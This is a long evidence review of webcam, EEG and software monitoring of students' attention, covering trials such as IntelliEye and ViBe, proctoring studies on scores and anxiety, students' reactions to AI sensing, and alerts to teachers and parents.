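Most of these trials lasted a session or two and used volunteers. *IntelliEye* (Robal, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people would use an attention monitor in a real course if given the choice. The course was an introduction to aeronautical engineering from Delft University of Technology, open online to anyone, and its learners' median age was in the low twenties.

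For 74 days, learners could turn on IntelliEye, a program that checked the webcam image for a face. It recorded a lapse if it found no face and the mouse was still, or if the learner had switched to another browser tab. IntelliEye did all its processing on the learner's computer, and the webcam video never left that computer.

Robal and colleagues randomly assigned each learner one of three alerts: a red border that flashed around the video, a bell that rang until the lapse ended, or a pause in the video. A paused video resumed automatically when the learner returned. It continued from where it had stopped if she had been away for less than 1.5 seconds, went back three seconds if she had been away for up to ten seconds, and went back ten seconds after longer absences.

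Few learners chose to use IntelliEye. Of the 2,612 who visited the course, 2,049 had a suitable device, and only 658 of those (32%) ever switched it on. Only 35 used it in three or more sessions. These were already the keenest learners, who watched a median of 103 minutes of video, against 22 minutes for those who used it less often or not at all.

Robal and colleagues asked learners who switched the system off for good to explain why, and 379 did. Of these, 35% saw no need for it, 22% had a webcam that didn't work, and 17% cited privacy. Only 7% complained that the alerts disturbed them. A few said they were multitasking on purpose.

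The more disruptive alerts changed behaviour. In the first half of learners' sessions, the average lapse lasted about half a minute with the bell or the pause and nearly four minutes with the red border. Learners were also less willing to put up with the bell and the pause, keeping IntelliEye on throughout 39% of those sessions, compared with 52% of sessions with the border. None of the alerts produced learning gains. IntelliEye counted a learner as attentive whenever her face was in view, so the shorter lapses show that people returned to their screens faster but may be weak evidence of what they were thinking.

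Learners can turn off a voluntary system if its response to a flag is too harsh, which limits how harsh that response can be. They can't turn off a compulsory system, so its designers alone decide how harsh the response is.

### ViBe, where monitoring was compulsory

An internship programme at the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar teaches undergraduates on ViBe, an online learning platform. In *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning*, Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), who work at the same institute, studied one summer's interns.

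Before the first video, an intern allows access to the camera and microphone, registers a photograph of her face, accepts a consent form and a proctoring declaration, and switches to full-screen mode. During the video, the software uses the webcam to check that she is present, her face matches the photograph, nobody else is in view, and nothing blocks or blurs the picture. It also listens for speech. If a check fails, an alert covers the video and shows her webcam image and the reason for the interruption.

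If the problem lasts about two seconds, or if the camera detects a second person or an unfamiliar face, the video pauses and goes back to the start of the current segment. The software also saves a webcam snapshot for the instructor. Under the course rules, an intern can't skip ahead, a failed quiz sends her back to the video before it, and a low enough score can restart the whole sequence.

ViBe allows only two seconds, and drinking from a bottle can easily take longer. Robal and colleagues asked 20 people to act out typical behaviour at a computer, such as repositioning themselves in the chair, and found that the longest actions took about five seconds. They therefore combined five seconds of readings before deciding that a learner was inattentive.

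Meenakshi V and colleagues collected free-text answers from 15 interns who had dropped out of the first main course and 36 who had continued to the next one. Both questionnaires asked what studying on the platform was like, but neither mentioned monitoring. Eighteen of the 51 respondents (7 who had dropped out and 11 who had continued) still brought up what the researchers call "focus-monitoring", which covers both the sensors and the course rules.

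Four of those seven dropouts gave it as their main reason for leaving. Two of the four objected to rules that had worked as intended, one to the score threshold that sends learners back and the other to the restrictions on playback. The remaining two blamed the sensors. One said a slight head movement had restarted the video. The other never reached a video because the check of their surroundings raised a flag before the course began. The other eight dropouts left for unrelated reasons, such as lack of time or videos that would not load.

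Among the interns who stayed, four had only praise, five had only complaints, and two had both. One liked that keeping the video open "meant i can not multi task". Another reported that the video restarted "even if i am drinking water". A third said that the platform created a studious environment, but that the face check raised an identity problem during note-taking. In a compulsory survey at the end of the second course, which up to 634 people answered, the average ratings were 3.64 out of 5 for whether the checkpoints were worth it and 3.72 for ease while monitored.

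The platform's logs contain 14,529 flags from 448 students, with a median of 20 flags per student and a maximum of 253. All but one of the flags came from face recognition, so they mostly reflect trouble confirming who was in front of the camera and are a poor guide to how often students' attention lapsed. Nearly all the flags date from after ViBe tightened its face-matching threshold in June 2026.

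The log also leaves out students who were never flagged and does not record whether a flag was correct. It comes from the second course, whereas the dropouts had left during the first. Among the 103 students whom the researchers could match to a survey answer, those flagged more often were not significantly less comfortable with the monitoring (a correlation of −0.13).

Meenakshi V and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from the severity of the response. They note that none of the 18 respondents objected to being observed in principle, and that the complaints were about misread movements and the loss of finished work. The respondents' accounts support the idea that people most resent losing finished work. One intern called the camera detection "good" and complained only about having to watch everything again.

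The absence of any objection in principle is much weaker evidence, because monitoring was a condition of taking the course. Students who found it unacceptable may never have enrolled, as the researchers acknowledge. In Delft's course, where learners could refuse, about two-thirds of those with a suitable device did, and 64 people gave privacy as their reason. Indian interns differ in many ways from learners in an open course, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat silence in a short survey as approval.

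The study had no group without monitoring, so nobody can say whether ViBe raised or lowered the completion rate. Respondents chose whether to answer. A single researcher classified all the answers, and one different judgement would change the count from 4 of 7 dropouts to 3 or 5. No ethics board reviewed the study, and the researchers relied on the consent interns had given when they enrolled.

The researchers mainly propose replacing the rewind with a pause that the learner can dismiss. One objection is that this would remove the enforcement that some interns valued. The researchers answer that ViBe could log each dismissal, show it to the instructor, and keep the restart for repeated flags or doubts about the learner's identity.

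The researchers have not tested the dismiss button, and it might help less than it seems to. Four interns left mainly because of the monitoring and the rules, and only the one whose head movement restarted the video would clearly have benefited. The intern who failed the opening check needed a more tolerant check, as the researchers also recommend, and the other two needed different course rules. Logging dismissals also leaves any consequence to the instructor instead of the software. A student who knows her instructor will see every dismissal may not feel free to use the button.

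### Limits that learners set for themselves

Some of ViBe's interns were glad that the platform stopped them from multitasking. Students can also set up such restraints themselves. Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, tested three tools for doing this with 657 volunteers in a nine-week open online statistics course from Stanford University.

The first tool was a commitment device, a way to bind oneself in advance. Students set their own daily time limit for distracting websites, and the software enforced it. The second tool reminded students when they had spent a certain time on such sites. The third offered to block those sites for up to an hour whenever a student went to the course website. Patterson compared each tool with a control group.

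Students with the commitment device spent about five and a half hours (24%) more on the course than the control group, and their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher. Their completion rate was 11 percentage points (40%) higher. The reminder had no measurable effect. The blocking tool had smaller positive effects that were not statistically significant. The gains from the commitment device were largest among students who were already predicted to do well, based on Patterson's data.

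The reminder is the closest of the three to an attention prompt, because software sends it when it detects off-task behaviour, but it had no effect. The successful tool was stricter. Unlike with ViBe, the student chose the limit beforehand, while she was thinking about her goals. The tool also relied on minutes spent on a website, which software can count without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

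Patterson's experiment can't show that chosen restraint works and imposed restraint doesn't, because nobody in it had a limit imposed by someone else. The blocking tool, which students also chose whether to use, had no clear effect. An older experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, which Patterson describes, did compare the two kinds of restraint. Students hired to proofread papers did better when they could set binding deadlines for themselves than when they had a single final deadline, and those who had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them did best of all. A parent who favours firm rules could fairly cite that result, but the rules were deadlines, which don't require judging whether anyone was paying attention.

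Patterson's result also comes from one course, in which 18% of students took part. Gains of this kind often shrink in larger trials. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* reports a test of several established interventions with a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) reported that these attempts to lift completion rates "fall flat".

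Neurofeedback gives the learner more control than any of Patterson's tools, because it lets her decide how to respond. She wears an EEG headband, watches her brain activity change on a display and practises steering it. The Yangtse Evening Post's *无创脑机接口进高校* (2026) describes a project at a vocational university in Nanjing, in which students try to keep a ball steady in the middle of a screen. When the software infers that the wearer's attention has slipped, the ball starts to drift. The software does not pause or lock anything. BrainCo's headband, by contrast, shows the reading to everyone in the room.

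The Nanjing team first records each student while focused, relaxed and distracted, then fits a separate model to that student. This is a sensible way to handle the poor accuracy of EEG detectors on new people, and it is practical here because the student has chosen to sit through the calibration. If the system misreads her, it only makes a ball wobble.

The team says that students keep to the training, in sessions of about half an hour, and that its effects have improved over several versions. These are the developers' own claims about a device they hope to turn into a consumer product. They plan a larger sample and an outside evaluation. It will be harder to establish whether a student who learns to steady the ball also concentrates better on a textbook, without a headband or an on-screen signal when her attention drifts.

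## What being watched does to motivation, performance and anxiety

In nearly all the trials described so far, the software responded to a flag by asking a question, ringing a bell or rewinding a video. Students may have been reacting only to those interventions. But knowing that a camera is on could also change how a student works, even if the software never flags her.

To isolate the effect of being watched, researchers need two groups with the same task and the same consequences, only one of which believes it is being watched. This is hard to arrange. The nearest comparison in education is between students who take an exam with a webcam and students who take it without one, but the webcam also adds a consequence because it might expose cheating. The best-known experiment on children comes closer to this design, but it dates from 1975.

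### Why watching might harm or help

One explanation for harm comes from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. It predicts that people lose some intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, when they feel that someone else is in charge. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2011) describe interpretation as a key factor. A person can see an event as controlling, meaning pressure to behave in a certain way, or as informational, meaning useful feedback on how she is doing. They add that people differ in how readily they see their actions as their own. So a camera might reduce one pupil's interest in history and leave her neighbour's unchanged.

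Being watched may also make students anxious about being judged, which should affect their test scores. *Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* sets out the usual theory that solving a problem takes working memory, the small mental store for information in use, and that worry competes for that space. If this is right, being watched should lower scores most among students who worry a lot.

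A watched student may also divert effort from her work to looking attentive, by keeping her head up and her eyes on the screen. Or she may censor herself by not looking something up or not writing down a half-formed idea. Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, cite research in which surveillance made people more cautious online and less willing to dissent. Experiments on students rarely measure self-censorship, although it is an obvious worry with software that scans what pupils type.

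The argument for monitoring is that people work harder and cheat less when they think someone will notice. Some of the interns on the ViBe platform valued the monitoring for roughly this reason. The software doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect, as long as students believe it works. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* describes a controlled test of one widely used proctoring program with 30 computer science students, six of whom were asked to cheat. Proctorio flagged none of the six, and a human check caught only one. If a program like that reduces cheating, it must do so almost entirely by deterrence, which could fade once students tell each other how little it detects.

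### Children watched at play

In 1975 the psychologists Mark Lepper and David Greene published an experiment in which 80 preschool children aged four and five tried a new activity in individual sessions. Some expected to earn a chance to play with very attractive toys, and others did not know a reward was coming. Independently of the reward, the researchers told some children that a television camera would monitor their performance. Two weeks later, observers unobtrusively measured the children's interest in the activity in their ordinary classrooms.

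Children showed less interest if they had expected a reward, and also if they had been monitored by camera.

This study comes close to isolating the effect of being watched. The camera did not prompt or penalise the children, and their loss of interest appeared two weeks later in a different room. The study doesn't fully separate being watched from being judged, because the children were told the camera was there to monitor their performance.

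Lepper and Greene explained such results by "overjustification". A child who draws because she likes drawing, and is then given an outside reason to draw, may come to think that she drew for the outside reason. When that reason goes away, she loses some of her interest. They later narrowed the claim to activities that the child already found at least somewhat interesting, done under conditions that make the outside reason obvious. If the 14-year-old doing algebra at the kitchen table enjoys algebra, the webcam could reduce her enjoyment. If she has always disliked it, the theory does not predict a loss, and her parents can fairly say that there was no interest to protect.

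Researchers have studied the effect of rewards since at least 1971, when Edward Deci found that paying college students could reduce their interest in an enjoyable task. Others repeated the finding with high school and preschool pupils. Researchers have studied the effect of surveillance alone much less, so conclusions about it depend heavily on this experiment, which had 80 children and one session each.

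The best-known follow-up, by Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson in 1993, tested whether the watcher's apparent purpose matters. Watching reduced university students' later interest in a task when they believed the watcher wanted to evaluate them or check that they were following instructions, but not when they thought the watcher was merely curious. This fits the distinction between controlling and informational events. It also gives schools a reason to explain why they monitor, though explaining may not help much, because schools usually do monitor students to check on and evaluate them.

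It is harder to say whether observation alone sustains effort over weeks of ordinary study, because trials such as IntelliEye combined the camera with alerts. There is far more data on workplaces. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved employees' performance, and it found a small increase in stress. Workplaces are only an analogy, though, because employees are adults who are paid for their output, which an employer can often count more easily than a school can measure learning.

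### Why scores fall when a proctor is present

Students tend to score lower when someone supervises the exam. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* summarises a meta-analysis of 49 studies published between 2001 and 2017, in which people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on unsupervised tests. That would move an average candidate from the 50th to roughly the 58th percentile. The original studies did not check whether the tests measured the same ability in both settings.

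Students may score lower under supervision because they cheat when unsupervised, in which case the supervised score is closer to what they know. If supervision lowers scores by making students anxious, though, the supervised score understates what they know.

*Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams* (Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which students on an introductory microeconomics course sat the same closed-book final exam online, some of them watched over a Google Meet video call. The watched students scored significantly lower. After looking for signs of anxiety and for differences between types of student, Alguacil and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to cheating by students who were not watched.

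Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, reached the same conclusion by another argument. Scores fell in two online courses after the university introduced webcam recording, and students' known characteristics predicted their scores better than before. Cheating can let weak students match strong ones, so scores should become easier to predict if the webcam reduced cheating. But anxiety could have the same effect if it mostly lowered the scores of students who were already weak.

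Other researchers think anxiety explains part of the fall. McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026), in *Watching you watching me*, compared sections of three online psychology courses with 112 students in total. Some sections had virtual proctoring for the first exam only, and the others never had it. Proctored students scored lower, whether or not the exam was open-book, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the loss to test anxiety. That kind of analysis can't establish that anxiety was the cause, because students who know less may also feel more anxious.

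*Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024) reports a larger randomised experiment in a macroeconomics course at a public university in Illinois. About half the class, 567 students with an average age of 19, agreed to take part. Each sat three online midterm exams, one of them, chosen at random, on a laptop in a classroom with a human proctor. Students scored 7.8% lower on the proctored exam.

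The students also filled in a questionnaire that scores test anxiety from 1 to 5. Each extra point went with an additional loss of about 2.7% when a proctor was present. The average score was 3.0, so anxiety could in principle account for the whole effect, assuming anxious students cheat no more than calm ones when nobody is watching. But a student who dreads exams may be more tempted to message a friend for the answers, and would then lose more when a proctor prevents it.

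The results by gender are also inconclusive. Highly anxious men scored about 7.5% lower with a proctor, while women with moderate or high anxiety scored slightly higher, though not significantly. If worry uses up working memory, it's not clear why it would do so only in men. The proctored students took the test in a classroom while the others chose where to take it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of supervision from that of location. *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, an earlier pair of field experiments that Vázquez also worked on, found that proctoring lowered scores by 11%, and that a human proctor lowered them more than a remote tool did.

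One way to separate the explanations is to make cheating difficult for everybody and vary how the university watches. Woldeab and Brothen (2019) did something like this in *21st Century Assessment*, although that was not their stated purpose. Of 631 undergraduates on an introductory psychology course at a large American university, 587 took the final exam in a computerised testing centre with staff present, and 44 took it elsewhere while ProctorU employees watched through a webcam. The two groups averaged 156 and 155 out of 200, respectively.

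When both groups were supervised, the webcam made no visible difference on average. This somewhat supports the view that the losses in other studies come largely from cheating in unsupervised exams. The support is limited because only 44 students had the webcam, they were not randomly assigned to it, and they had lower college entrance scores but more completed courses than the rest. Testing centre staff may also have made students as anxious as the webcam did.

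### What proctoring does to anxiety

*The fear of big brother* (Conijn et al., 2022), the largest study of anxiety under proctoring, surveyed 1,760 students in 105 courses at one faculty of a Dutch university, in four waves over a year of pandemic teaching. Students reported more test anxiety when an exam was proctored, but proctoring did not affect their scores, how hard they found the exam, or how tempted they said they were to cheat.

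The finding on temptation is weak evidence against deterrence, because students may not admit to temptation in a survey, and a student who is just as tempted as before can still decide not to risk cheating. The finding on performance is more surprising given the losses elsewhere. The courses without proctoring may already have redesigned their exams to make cheating less useful. The study was not randomised, so the courses that used proctoring may also have differed in other ways. Anxiety also depended on money worries, gender, reliable equipment and having a dedicated place to study.

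Averages can hide losses for particular students. In Woldeab and Brothen's 2019 study, more anxious students tended to score lower. The correlation between anxiety and score was −0.17 among all students and −0.44 among the 44 with the webcam. The more anxious half of those 44 averaged about 145 points out of 200, and the less anxious half about 162. The anxious students also reported feeling less comfortable with the proctors.

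Woldeab and Brothen overstate these findings when they call them strong indications of harm. Anxious students do worse in most exams, so the 17-point gap needs to be compared with the gap in the testing centre. The difference between the two correlations just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 44 people, the true correlation under the webcam could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to −0.17, and the weaker end of that range matches the figure for everyone. In a later paper, Woldeab and Brothen placed less blame on the technology, arguing that students react mainly to being examined and that their general level of anxiety may matter most.

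Students from poorer backgrounds may also lose more marks when proctored. Landys (2025), in *Enhancing Online STEM Education*, studied six sections of her own online biology course for advanced undergraduates and some graduates. All students could use their notes in exams but had to work alone. The first four sections were unsupervised, and the last two used Proctorio, which records the webcam, screen and microphone. On three questions that every section answered, students scored 66.1% with proctoring and 77.6% without it, and the gap between richer and poorer students was wider with proctoring. Landys couldn't tell whether the poorer students had cheated more without the software or coped worse with it.

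She also measured motivation at the start and end of each 11-week course, which exam studies seldom do. Proctoring had no detectable effect on any of five kinds of motivation, including intrinsic motivation. On a survey of attitudes to biology, unproctored students moved away from experts' views in four of seven categories, while proctored students held steady. This is some evidence against applying the preschool experiment directly to adults. But three recorded exams in a term are a much lighter burden than a camera running in every lesson. The sections ran at different points in the pandemic, which could itself have affected attitudes.

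Many students don't mind online proctoring. *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test* reports that medical students generally did not have a negative attitude towards it. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* reports that some candidates found the software reassuring because someone could step in if the technology failed. In *Students’ Experiences with Online Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2026) describe the literature as fragmented and lacking a standard measure of students' experiences, which makes it hard to say what share of students find proctoring upsetting.

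Very little of this research covers school pupils. *ONLINE TEST ANXIETY AND EXAM PERFORMANCE OF INTERNATIONAL BACCALAUREATE DIPLOMA PROGRAMME STUDENTS* describes a survey of 200 students on a programme usually taken between the ages of 16 and 19. They were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach, and all had taken online tests during the pandemic. The survey can't separate the effect of a webcam from the effect of sitting important exams at home in 2020.

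### Effort spent on looking right

Disabled students give the clearest accounts of putting effort into how they appear. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 adults at American colleges and universities who had official exam accommodations, such as extra time, and had recently taken an online exam with some form of monitoring. Most said exams made them anxious even without monitoring. Seven said the monitoring harmed their focus, either because it made them anxious or because they were busy controlling their movements.

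Several students had developed routines to avoid being flagged. One who bites her nails put up a sign reminding herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Another, who has ADHD and makes repetitive movements, tried to sit still and look straight ahead, but found that this made her more agitated. She also wondered whether she could close her eyes to picture something without seeming suspicious. Closing the eyes to think can also lower an EEG engagement score, so a student wearing an EEG headband would likewise have to choose between thinking in her usual way and getting a good score.

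Flags also had consequences for some students. One student, who leans towards the screen to see it, reached the maximum number of flags, and the proctor ended her exam midway. She was allowed to retake it, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often. She now hurries through exams so that her instructors have less footage to review. In a study of average scores, any marks she loses by hurrying would probably be mistaken for poor knowledge of the subject.

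Non-disabled candidates describe something similar. One person quoted in *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* could not just think about the questions: "I had to constantly remind myself about my behaviour". In a survey of 11 undergraduate science courses in spring 2021, Lane found that students' concerns about proctoring were closely tied to technical problems, harm to mental health and fear of being wrongly accused of cheating.

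Sixteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and Kwapisz and colleagues don't claim they do. Their participants also disagreed. Two said they could forget about the monitoring, and one had no complaint because he felt he had agreed to it. Most accepted, sometimes grudgingly, that universities need to prevent cheating. That justification doesn't apply to a camera that watches a student during ordinary study, when there is no exam.

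### What changes when students learn that software is sensing them

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, tested students' reactions to attention monitoring during study. They recruited students at Australian universities through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 132 after removing nine who failed an attention check. All were at least 18, and about half were 18 to 24.

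Each participant watched six short videos of a learning task on a screen and imagined using the system shown. The first two videos showed the system offering help, with no mention of sensing. In one, it displayed a hint, and in the other it announced that a teacher would soon come over. The other four videos showed the same two kinds of help, but participants learned that AI was observing them, either by tracking their gaze to detect attention or by reading their faces to detect emotion. After each video, they rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

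Students' average agreement with "I feel anxious about using the system to learn" rose from 3.03 without sensing to 4.22 with it. Belief that the system would make learning easier fell from 3.60 to 2.56, and belief that it would improve their grades fell from 3.50 to 2.66. Disclosing the sensing changed agreement with every statement except that the system would help so much that they wouldn't really learn.

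The overall anxiety figures average two quite different kinds of help. Separating them gives a better view of what observation does by itself:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Hint, no sensing mentioned | Hint, sensing disclosed | Teacher, no sensing mentioned | Teacher, sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 2.22 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 4.50 |
| Uncomfortable | 2.56 | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.55 |
| Afraid of making mistakes | 2.33 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 4.10 |
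| In control of own pace | 3.59 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 1.86 |

The hint is the cleaner comparison because it is private, mild and the same in both cases. Telling students that the hint was based on sensing raised anxiety by 1.7 points, to about the level an approaching teacher caused without sensing. The prospect of a teacher approaching was already unpleasant, so disclosure had less room to make it worse. In written comments, students said they wanted to choose when to ask for help and feared embarrassment in front of classmates.

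The type of sensing made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Anxiety, for example, averaged 4.24 with gaze tracking and 4.19 with emotion detection. Han and colleagues had expected students to prefer gaze tracking, partly because European law treats emotion recognition more strictly. Participants seem to have objected to being observed at all and to have cared little which signal the software used.

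Of the 132 students, 78 wrote about anxiety or discomfort at constant monitoring, and 66 wrote about disruption to their learning or loss of control over it. One expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive", which they thought would be more distracting. Another threatened to come to class in a mask and sunglasses. A student on the autism spectrum expected that unusual facial expressions and eye contact would trigger unwanted attention.

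There are good reasons to think that the experiment overstates the effect:

- Nobody used a real system. People who imagine a camera may think about it much more than people who have had one on for a month. In the ViBe study, where monitoring was real and compulsory, no respondent rejected it in principle, though those who did may never have enrolled.
- The two videos without sensing always came first. Participants could compare everything that followed with them, and may have been getting bored or irritated by the end. A random order would have dealt with this, though it would have been awkward, since people can't forget that they have heard about sensing.
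- Some statements mentioned observation in their own wording, for example "It is uncomfortable to think that my learning progress is observed." Agreement was bound to rise once observation was part of the story. The statement about anxiety did not have this problem.

Han and colleagues also used the wrong statistical test. They compared conditions with Mann–Whitney tests, which assume that every rating comes from a different person, but the 792 ratings came from 132 people who gave six each. They should have used a paired test, which compares each person's ratings with one another. The mistake makes the reported significance levels unreliable, but it doesn't affect the averages, and a shift of 1.2 points on a five-point scale would probably still be significant under a paired test. The order of the videos is a more serious problem because no reanalysis can remove it.

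The students then compared six ethical concerns in all 15 possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that worried them more. The autonomy concern was that students would have no choice about whether and how the technology is used. Students chose autonomy 515 times, in about 78% of the comparisons that included it, and privacy 462 times. Transparency (269), failure to help students learn (261), accuracy (248) and fairness (240) were chosen much less often.

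Han and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning paired choices into a scale. It gives each concern a strength, and the chance that students choose one concern over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. The strengths are 0.39 for autonomy, 0.27 for privacy and 0.08 for fairness, so a typical student would choose autonomy over privacy about 59% of the time and over fairness about 83% of the time.

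The ranking shows what students worry about, which is not quite the same as what they value most. A student may rate accuracy low because she assumes the software works, then rate it much higher after a week of false flags. Participants also made their choices right after seeing four videos of systems that watched them without asking, which probably brought consent to mind. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one part of autonomy, the power to accept or refuse the system.

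Views on autonomy and privacy may vary with age and culture. One study participant objected to automatic calls to the teacher, saying that university students are adults and should be treated that way. A 14-year-old can't make that argument, and it is still unclear whether pupils of that age would also put autonomy first.

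## What happens when teachers and parents receive the data

Students in the Australian video experiment disliked the idea of software calling a teacher over. But a teacher can find out why a pupil has stopped working, which an on-screen prompt can't do, and a parent can help the pupil catch up. Whether a report helps or harms depends on what it contains and whether the adult who gets it can check it.

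| Route | Who receives it | What that person can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Live dashboard | A teacher, during the lesson | Look at the pupil, ask what is wrong, help her, or ignore the flag |
| Urgent alert | A school administrator or counsellor, at any hour | Read the flagged text, speak to the pupil, call her parents, refer her or discipline her |
| Message or score sent home | A parent, often hours later | Ask about it, help, take away privileges or punish |
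| Referral | A mental health professional or the police | Assess her and arrange care, or visit her home, detain or arrest her |

A teacher can check a flag within seconds by glancing at the pupil. A parent who gets an attention score in the evening cannot go back and observe the lesson, and a police officer who gets a flagged message may never have met the child.

### Teachers who can see who is stuck

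When a class works on tutoring software, each pupil is on a different problem and the teacher can't easily tell who needs help. *Student Learning Benefits Of A Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool In AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2018) describes smart glasses called Lumilo that alert teachers to situations the software handles badly. The teacher sees an icon for a pupil who has gone idle, is guessing rapidly, is clicking through hints to get the answer, or keeps making mistakes without getting anywhere.

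The experiment took place in middle school maths classes (pupils usually aged 11 to 14). Teachers wore the full version of the glasses in some classes, a reduced version that showed only basic information in others, and no glasses in the rest. Pupils learned most when the teacher had the full version, and those with lower prior achievement gained the most. Even with the reduced version, pupils were less likely to try to "game" the program, according to Tes (2018), a British education magazine.

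Holstein and colleagues caution that pupils may have worked harder simply because they knew a teacher was monitoring them. That can't easily explain the whole gain, because pupils whose teachers wore the reduced version of the glasses could see them too, yet learned less than pupils whose teachers had the full set of icons.

The glasses report learning behaviour based on the software's log of answers and hints, without gaze tracking or brain signals. A teacher who sees that a pupil keeps making mistakes after reading the hints knows roughly what to explain. A low attention score might send her to the same pupil, but she wouldn't know what the problem was. The US government's education research institute is now funding a successor, Lumilo 2, with a grant of nearly $2 million that runs until June 2027 (IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student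 Learning* (2024)).

### Text messages to parents about missed work

The best evidence on reports to parents comes from Kanawha County, West Virginia. Parents there could log in to a website that showed their child's grades and missing work, but only about a third had ever done so. Parents also tended to overestimate their children's grades and underestimate how many assignments were missing. *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology* (Bergman and Chan, 2021) tested what happened when the school sent the information to parents instead.

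The trial ran in 22 middle and high schools, with pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. Bergman and Chan connected text-messaging software to the teachers' electronic gradebooks. On Mondays, parents learned how many assignments their child had missed in each course during the past week. On Wednesdays, they learned how many classes the child had missed. At the end of each month, they got a warning about any course in which the child's average was below 70%.

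The parents of 1,137 pupils agreed to take part. Bergman and Chan randomly chose which year groups in each school would get the messages, and did not tell school staff which ones they had chosen. Over the first year, families assigned to get the messages received 52 on average. Sending all 32,472 messages cost about $63.

Pupils whose parents got no alerts failed about one course each on average. The alerts cut failures by 27%, or roughly one fewer failed course for every four pupils. Pupils whose parents got alerts also attended 12% more classes and were slightly more likely to stay in the district. The gains came mostly from high school pupils and from pupils whose grades had been below the median, and lasted into the second year for both groups. The alerts had no significant effect on middle school pupils.

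It is less clear that pupils learned more. Their scores on classroom tests rose by 0.10 standard deviations, but their scores on state tests in maths and reading did not improve. Bergman and Chan point out that the state tests had no consequences for pupils, who spent about 100 minutes less on them than the test provider expected. Low effort is a reasonable explanation for the lack of improvement, but the result is also consistent with pupils handing in more work and passing more courses without learning much more maths.

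Only about one household in ten took part, mostly because parents did not answer the phone when researchers rang for consent, so the families in the trial may have been unusually keen. A later trial in Washington, DC, eases this concern. Bergman and Todd Rogers enrolled some parents automatically and let them opt out. More than 95% stayed in, and the effects were similar. The gradebook company had earlier paid Bergman for advice on its systems for contacting parents, but he and Chan registered their analysis plan before they had any results.

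The parents received information they could act on. Parent, pupil and teacher can all check whether a history essay is missing, and if the teacher forgot to record it, the pupil can produce the essay. She has no similar way to prove that she was paying attention on Tuesday morning.

In BOLD's *Engaging parents through technology improves academic outcomes*, Bergman describes an earlier trial in which he typed the messages to 242 parents himself. Grades and maths scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and absences and missed assignments fell by a quarter. Pupils did not always welcome the messages, and one mother stopped receiving them because her son had changed the phone number.

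### What parents learn from their children

That boy controlled what his mother knew by changing the number. Adolescents often do the same by choosing what to tell their parents. In 2000, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued that what parents know depends more on these choices than on parents' own efforts to find out.

Many studies had shown that teenagers whose parents "monitored" them got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr noticed that nearly all of those studies had measured what parents knew about their children's lives and assumed that the knowledge came from monitoring. In two samples of Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, they found that teenagers' willingness to tell their parents things predicted parents' knowledge more strongly than parents' own efforts to gather information.

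If they are right, the earlier studies may mostly have shown that children who talk to their parents do well. For attention monitoring, the worry is that a parent who gains a stream of data might lose a stream of conversation, and end up knowing less than before. That would depend on whether monitoring makes teenagers talk less, which studies have tested mainly by looking at parents who ask questions:

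- Research on a Swedish cohort, summarised in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, found that parents' questions had no protective effect of the kind that disclosure had. They could make things worse for teenagers with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents.
- *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (2026), which covered several countries, found that questions did not predict how much adolescents disclosed later, once the researchers accounted for other parenting practices.
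- *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (2019) points the other way. Within the same family, when parents asked more, adolescents told them more, and the reverse.

Monitoring software differs from a parent's question at dinner because a teenager can refuse to answer the question, or answer only part of it, and she knows what her parents have learned.

Other researchers think the field took Stattin and Kerr's finding too far. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that most of what parents know is what their children tell them, but argue that monitoring can work even when the parent learns nothing from it. Their example is a parent who turns on location tracking on a child's phone and never opens the app. The child may still stay away from certain places because the parent could check.

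One review found only three studies that tested how much of the effect of parental monitoring is explained by what parents know, and it reports a range of 6% to 34%, which would leave most of the effect unexplained by parents' knowledge. The range is uncertain because it comes from five results in two of the studies. The third study, of nearly 4,000 American high school pupils, couldn't provide a meaningful percentage because monitoring was associated with *more* substance use once the researchers held parents' knowledge constant. Perhaps parents ask more questions when they already suspect something. The data suggest that monitoring has effects apart from what parents know, but they don't establish that those effects are good.

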